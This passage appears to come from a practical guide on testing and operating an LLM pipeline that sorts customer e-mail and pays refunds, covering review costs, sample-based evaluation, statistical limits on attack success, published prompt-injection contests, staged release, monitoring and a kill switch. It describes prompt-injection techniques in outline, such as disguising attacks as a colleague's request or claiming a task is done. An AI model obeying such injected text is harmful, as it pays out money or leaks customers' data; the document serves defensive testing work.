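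An attacker's injection that changes the category can also raise the confidence score, and the old messages used for calibration would contain few such attacks, or none. The €50 limit and the check on the sender's address must therefore apply whatever the score.

### Fifty hours of review

The first version of the pipeline, in which the model does four jobs, gets something wrong in 776 of 10,000 messages a month. Suppose clerks review the 1,500 with the lowest scores, spend two minutes on each and catch 80% of the errors they meet:

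```
clerk time:                   1,500 × 2 minutes  = 50 hours
wrong messages in review:     776 × 0.60         = 466
errors the clerks catch:      466 × 0.80         = 373
messages still wrong:         776 - 373          = 403
```

Fifty hours of work would remove a little under half of the errors. Of the roughly 400 left, 310 never reach a clerk, so even perfect reviewers couldn't get below 310 unless they saw more messages or the messages were scored better. The 80% catch rate is also an assumption. If the clerks did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch 63 errors and leave 713. They should do better, since nearly a third of the messages in their queue are wrong and their task is to find errors.

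The supplier could instead review only proposed refunds. Suppose 900 messages a month lead to a proposed refund, and 70 of those refunds are wrong. Assume also that low scores would pick out 60% of the wrong refunds, the same share as for other errors.

| | Lowest scores reviewed | All proposed refunds reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages reviewed | 1,500 | 900 |
| Clerk time | 50 hours | 30 hours |
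| Messages still wrong | 403 | 720 |
| Wrong refunds still paid | 36 | 14 |

Reviewing refunds leaves many more errors in total but stops more wrong payments in less time. If the average refund is €40, the clerks prevent 56 wrong payments worth €2,240, or about €75 per hour of review. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, they would prevent fewer than ten wrong payments, worth about €13 an hour, and the review would cost more than it saved. The supplier needs to measure its clerks' catch rate to know whether the review saves money. The rate could well be lower than in the other queue, because only one refund in 13 is wrong and the clerks' attention may wander.

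The refund queue also protects the supplier better than it protects customers. When the model wrongly refuses Ms Brandt her €38.90, it proposes no refund, so her message never enters the queue. If the model refuses 300 claims a month, reviewing those refusals too would take another ten hours a month. In the redesigned version, a clerk already sees these claims, because the code pays valid claims but never refuses any claim on its own.

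## Testing before release and watching the pipeline in use

Before the redesigned mailbox pipeline pays anyone, the supplier needs to know how often it makes each kind of error and whether its limits hold. Published benchmarks don't cover this task, so the supplier has to run its own tests.

### A sample of real mail

The supplier can start with 1,000 old messages. Two clerks label each one separately, without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. If the clerks often disagree about a type of message, the written rule is probably unclear, and a model won't apply it consistently either.

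A random sample would consist mostly of easy messages. If 2% of the mail is in a less common language, a random thousand contains only about 20 such messages. The supplier therefore includes more of the rare and costly cases than normally arrive:

| Group | Share of all mail | Messages in the sample | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, one question | 80% | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Several questions | 10% | 200 | 12 | 6% |
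| Several orders | 8% | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Less common languages | 2% | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The pipeline got 49 of these messages wrong, or 4.9%, but hard messages are much rarer in the real mailbox. To estimate the real rate, the supplier weights each group by its share of the mail:

```
0.80 × 1% + 0.10 × 6% + 0.08 × 8% + 0.02 × 5% = 2.14%
```

That is about 214 messages a month. Ms Brandt's message belongs to the third group, which has the highest error rate.

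Developers should adjust the prompt using one half of the sample and keep the other half for the final test. Otherwise the prompt may fit those messages better than it fits new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and the supplier cares about the latter.

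### Pass marks set by cost

The overall error rate of 2.14% isn't enough to decide whether the pipeline is ready, because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose the pipeline would pay 600 refunds and send 3,000 delivery letters a month.

| Error | Cost of one | Acceptable number | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund that wasn't due | About €40 | 6 a month | 1% of refunds |
| Delivery letter to someone who asked about something else | A second message and an annoyed customer | 60 a month | 2% of delivery letters |
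| Message sent to a clerk needlessly | Two minutes | 500 a month | 5% of all messages |
| Order details sent to a stranger | A breach of privacy | None | No failure in any test |

No number of tests can prove that the pipeline will never send a letter to the wrong address. The supplier has to prevent this in code, by sending letters only to the recorded address, and then test that code.

The tests should run the whole pipeline on a copy of the system, with a test account at the payment provider and a mail server that stores emails without delivering them. After each test, software checks what the pipeline paid and sent. The tests should include duplicate messages, broken attachments and a lost connection during a payment.

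One test that takes little effort is to run the pipeline without the model and have a tester type the model's answers by hand. In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C writes that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the system's tools, and this test gives the tester that access. For example, the tester returns "damaged" with a stranger's order number, an order that already has a refund, or an order for €84. The code should refuse all three. A few dozen such cases cover most of the harmful requests an injection could produce, and because this is ordinary code, one run of each is normally enough.

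### How many tests are enough

If a share *p* of attacks would succeed, the chance that *n* independent tests contain no success is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The supplier can look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would be a 5% coincidence:

```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05    gives    p = 0.99%
```

If no attack succeeds in 300 tests, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a limit of 1% requires 299 tests.

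If a pipeline receives 100 hostile messages a month, a 1% success rate still means one successful attack a month. Establishing an upper limit of 0.1%, or about one success every ten months, takes about 3,000 tests in which no attack succeeds.

| Tests | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to honest mail. The supplier should compare the upper limit on the error rate, not the observed rate, with the 1% pass mark for refunds. If it tests 300 messages that lead to a refund, the pipeline fails with a single error. With 1,000 such messages, the pipeline can make up to four errors and still pass.

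*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula for error margins on test sets of fewer than a few hundred items. If no test fails, that formula gives a margin of zero, however few tests were run.

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which puts an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which one would succeed. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower the limit to 0.23%, but attempts in the same scenario aren't independent tests because they share its strengths and weaknesses.

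### Many copies of one attack

Attack collections have the same problem on a larger scale. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that train a language model to write injections. On 560 practice tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method worked on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons.

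This is probably because an attack program that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, can earn its reward by reusing it on other tasks. Both programs have rules that encourage variety, but the rules measure differences in wording. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique instead, they found that both collections soon stopped adding techniques that helped to explain attacks from another source.

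This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. In two of the three comparisons the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40, and Zorz notes that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The study also compares the trained copies with each other, so it doesn't show that training made the model weaker than it was before. A language model rated the coverage of techniques, and nobody has checked its ratings against human ones. A large collection isn't harmful in itself, since the researchers' own program, which rewarded new techniques, produced both the largest collection and the strongest defence.

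For the supplier, the lesson concerns counting. Suppose its 300 attack tests are 25 wordings of each of 12 techniques. A standard rough correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × *r*, where *r* is 0 if wordings of the same technique succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always do so together:

| *r* | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
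| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

The supplier won't know *r* in advance, but it can report the number of techniques next to the number of tests. To estimate uncertainty when several attacks share a task, *PACE* (2026) resamples whole tasks instead of single attacks.

Skilled testers can provide more evidence than a long list of ordinary prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, an attack campaign would beat a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is sound rise ninefold. If the ordinary prompts fool the weak system once in 1,000 tries and the sound one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far. These rates are invented. A high attack success rate isn't enough to make a test useful, because an attack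 that beats every system provides no evidence about which ones are sound.

### LLMail-Inject: attacking an e-mail assistant

The largest public test similar to the mailbox example is a contest that Microsoft and its partners ran between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant whose user asked it to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. Participants wrote the user an e-mail and won if the assistant read it, the defences missed it, and the assistant sent a particular message to an address the organisers had chosen. At the hardest level, that message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another e-mail.

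839 people made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 different texts. They knew how the defences worked and learned which stages each attempt had passed, but couldn't see the assistant's answer. Besides spotlighting, the defences were a text classifier that Microsoft sells, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the e-mail to look for a change of task. In the last arrangement, an attack had to beat all four defences.

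The table gives the share of teams that succeeded at the hardest level against GPT-4o-mini. The last column averages over all levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Failed attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | Not reported |

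Microsoft's own product performed worst, which makes the comparison more believable. Many of the attacks were worded like a colleague's hurried request. A similar disguise got the EchoLeak e-mail past a filter. When the organisers later replayed the first-phase attacks that had triggered an e-mail, the classifier detected 60% of them and the judge detected 99.4%.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. However, fewer people took part, and the organisers had changed so much at once that the result can't show which change helped.

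Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded from start to finish. That figure includes thousands of failed drafts, so it is a poor estimate of the supplier's risk. The share of teams that succeeded is more informative. Attacks that evaded the detectors were also less likely to make the assistant send anything. A supplier that tested its filter and its model separately would miss this trade-off.

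The contest also shows why security tests need to include legitimate tasks as well as attacks. With longer prompts, spotlighting stopped nearly every attack on Phi-3, the other model used, but perhaps only because Phi-3 could no longer interpret the marked-up text.

Both models are now old, but the attacks still work some of the time. When replayed against GPT-5 in a high-reasoning setting, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, although other agent benchmarks had measured a success rate of 0.2% or less against it. The supplier could adapt some of the published attacks to its own categories. If none succeeded, that would be only modest evidence of security, since developers may have trained newer models on the same texts.

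### Testers who know the defences

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much more often tailored attacks succeed. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest ready-made attack tested on AgentDojo worked against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

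CAISI then looked at five attacker goals separately. The average success rate was 57%, but both the rate and the harm varied widely between goals. An average gives an innocuous e-mail to a stranger the same weight as the theft of a user's largest files. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. These rates are for a model that is now out of date, but the method still applies.

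A later contest tested 13 models, and every one failed at least once. The organiser, Gray Swan, counted 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An owner who tests with borrowed attacks should therefore prefer those that beat a model at least as resistant as their own.

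For the mailbox example, two outside testers could have a week with the prompt, the code and the filter's scores. Their goals should be specific to the supplier:

- a refund after the 30 days, or a second refund on the same order
- a stranger's order details
- a link or promise in a letter that goes out
- the category "damaged" for a message that reports no damage
- a model bill above the daily cap

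Any of the first three would mean the code has a fault, which the supplier should fix before release. The fourth may well happen, but it would give a sender no more than they could get by lying.

### Releasing in stages

A small live trial provides less evidence than it seems to. If the pipeline handled 5% of the mail for a month, it would pay about 30 refunds. Even if all 30 were right, the upper limit on the rate of wrong refunds would still be nearly 10%.

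The supplier learns more by first running the pipeline on all its mail with payments and letters switched off. Clerks work as before, and software compares their decisions with those the pipeline would have made. A month of this covers 600 proposed refunds without the pipeline sending anyone a wrong letter. In the next stage, the pipeline prepares each action and a clerk approves it. After that, the pipeline acts alone, at first only on refunds up to €15.

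### What to log and what to watch

For each message, the supplier should record enough to reconstruct what happened:

```
{"message": "0915-0212", "sender_verified": true,
 "hidden_text_removed": false,
 "model_version": 3, "prompt_version": 14,
 "answer": {"category": "damaged", "order_number": "48213"},
 "action": "refund", "amount": 38.90, "tokens": 1480}
```

The original message and the cleaned version belong in a separate store that few people can open, and the supplier might delete them after 90 days. The pipeline's account may add log entries but not change or delete them, so an attacker who takes over the account can't erase evidence of the attack.

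The supplier can then choose a few measures with a clear alarm level:

| Measure | Usual value | Alarm | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds in a day | 20 | 34 | Fraud, a bad batch of parts, a changed prompt |
| "Technical" messages in a week | 15% | Below 12% or above 18% | A new product, a changed model |
| Orders that don't match the sender | About 33 a day | More than 5 from one address | Someone guessing order numbers |
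| Hidden text that names a category | None | Any | An injection attempt |
| Tokens for one message | 1,500 | 10,000 | A loop, or an attack on the bill |

If refunds arrive independently at an average of 20 a day, a day with 34 or more will occur by chance about once a year. An alarm set below 34 would catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms.

A patient attacker can stay below these levels. If someone uses an injection to get one wrong refund a day, the daily total barely changes, but about one refund in 21 is now wrong. A clerk who reads 25 randomly chosen refund cases a week has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund in the first week, and 91% within two weeks. The clerk still has to recognise it, which is possible if the message reports no damage but not if it contains a plausible lie.

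Planted messages help to detect sudden changes. Every day the supplier sends the pipeline 20 messages with known right answers, from test customers whose orders lead to a test payment account. If an update makes the model misread one type of message 30% of the time and ten of the planted messages are of that type, the supplier has a 97% chance of noticing within a day. This method can't reveal problems with types of message that aren't among the 20.

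### Testing again after every change

A new model version, a reworded prompt or a changed category list can fix some errors and introduce others. The supplier should run the old and new versions on the same messages and look at the ones where they differ. If the new version corrects 25 of the old one's errors in 1,000 messages but makes 18 new ones, the net gain of seven could easily be due to chance. The 18 new errors matter more, and someone should read them all, since they may include a type of refund that the old version handled correctly.

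A model can answer the same message differently each time, so each test message needs several runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model's refusals of harmful requests. A single run disagreed with the majority of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts, and taking the majority of three runs reduced this to about 5%. Attacks need more runs than honest messages. If an attack works 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, and 50 runs still have about an 8% chance.

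### A switch that keeps the queue

The supplier needs a switch that quickly stops the pipeline from sending payments and letters, while incoming messages continue to arrive and wait in order. The program that holds the payment key checks the switch immediately before each payment, and the mail program does the same before each letter. Any clerk may stop payments and letters, but restarting them requires both a developer and a manager.

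Customers whose messages are waiting receive a fixed acknowledgement, and clerks handle urgent cases by hand. The delay does not make anyone miss the 30-day limit, because the code uses the date the supplier's own server received the message. The supplier should test the switch every month, because a fault in it could otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency.

### One incident from first signal to restart

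On Monday evening, a developer adds a sentence to the prompt so that the model recognises complaints about packaging. The regression tests pass.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 17:40 | The day's 34th refund sets off the alarm |
| 17:45 | A clerk turns on the switch |
| 18:00 | A developer copies the logs and notes the model and prompt versions |
| 18:30 | Clerks start reading all 37 refund cases since Monday's change |
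| 19:30 | They find 17 wrong refunds, worth about €680 |
| Wednesday 9:00 | The developer restores the old prompt and tests it, with the 17 messages added |
| 11:00 | The pipeline restarts, and a clerk approves every refund until Friday |

The clerk can't tell from the first signal whether the cause is an attack, so the clerk stops the payments before anyone investigates. The developer then compares the 37 messages. None has hidden text, no address appears twice, and most of the customers have bought from the supplier for years. Two messages contain nearly the same sentence, but a clerk finds that both customers copied it from the courier's delivery notice.

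The 17 wrong cases all describe a crushed box with undamaged parts inside. The new sentence had made the model treat damaged packaging as a damaged part. Only two messages in the regression tests were about packaging, and none of the planted messages were.

Restoring the old prompt is safer than correcting the new one overnight, because the supplier already knows how the old one behaves. After the restart, the pipeline processes the roughly 200 waiting messages in order of arrival. The developer also checks the other messages processed since Monday for the opposite error, because customers with a valid claim may have received the wrong letter.

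The supplier lets the 17 customers keep the money because they did nothing wrong and asking for it back would cost more than it brought in. The supplier also adds 30 messages about packaging to the tests. From then on, nobody may change the prompt without testing the kinds of message the change concerns.

The supplier would have had to do more if this had been an attack. If the 17 messages had come from new accounts and shared one odd paragraph, it would have told its payment provider and kept refunds off until it had closed the route. If there had been any sign that someone had acted outside the pipeline's code, it would have had to replace every key on the installation. If a stranger had received customers' details, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would normally have required the supplier to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach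 was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Official guidance and the law

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises owners to manage prompt injection through careful design, building and operation. It puts most weight on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't use a language model, and less on keeping hostile text away from the model.

NIST's documents deal more with measurement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a non-binding draft on testing language models and agents, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Another NIST draft, from August 2026, is also non-binding but closer to the supplier's needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains the draft's four-stage method, which organisations can use to develop their own tests instead of relying on general ones.

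The EU's AI Act binds companies, but its strictest rules depend on what a system is used for. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so it covers the model that scored 400 applicants for the supplier. It probably doesn't cover the automated mailbox that issues refunds for gaskets. The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027.

Most of them fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. A company that builds a scorer for its own hiring can therefore be a provider. A provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, document the design, record events automatically and make human oversight possible. The system must also be appropriately accurate and secure. The Act requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's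 weaknesses to change its output, including through inputs designed to make a model err, though it doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

A company that uses such a system also has duties, even if it bought the software. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and tell applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, so the 90-day retention period that suits the mailbox's stored messages would be too short for the applicant scorer's logs.
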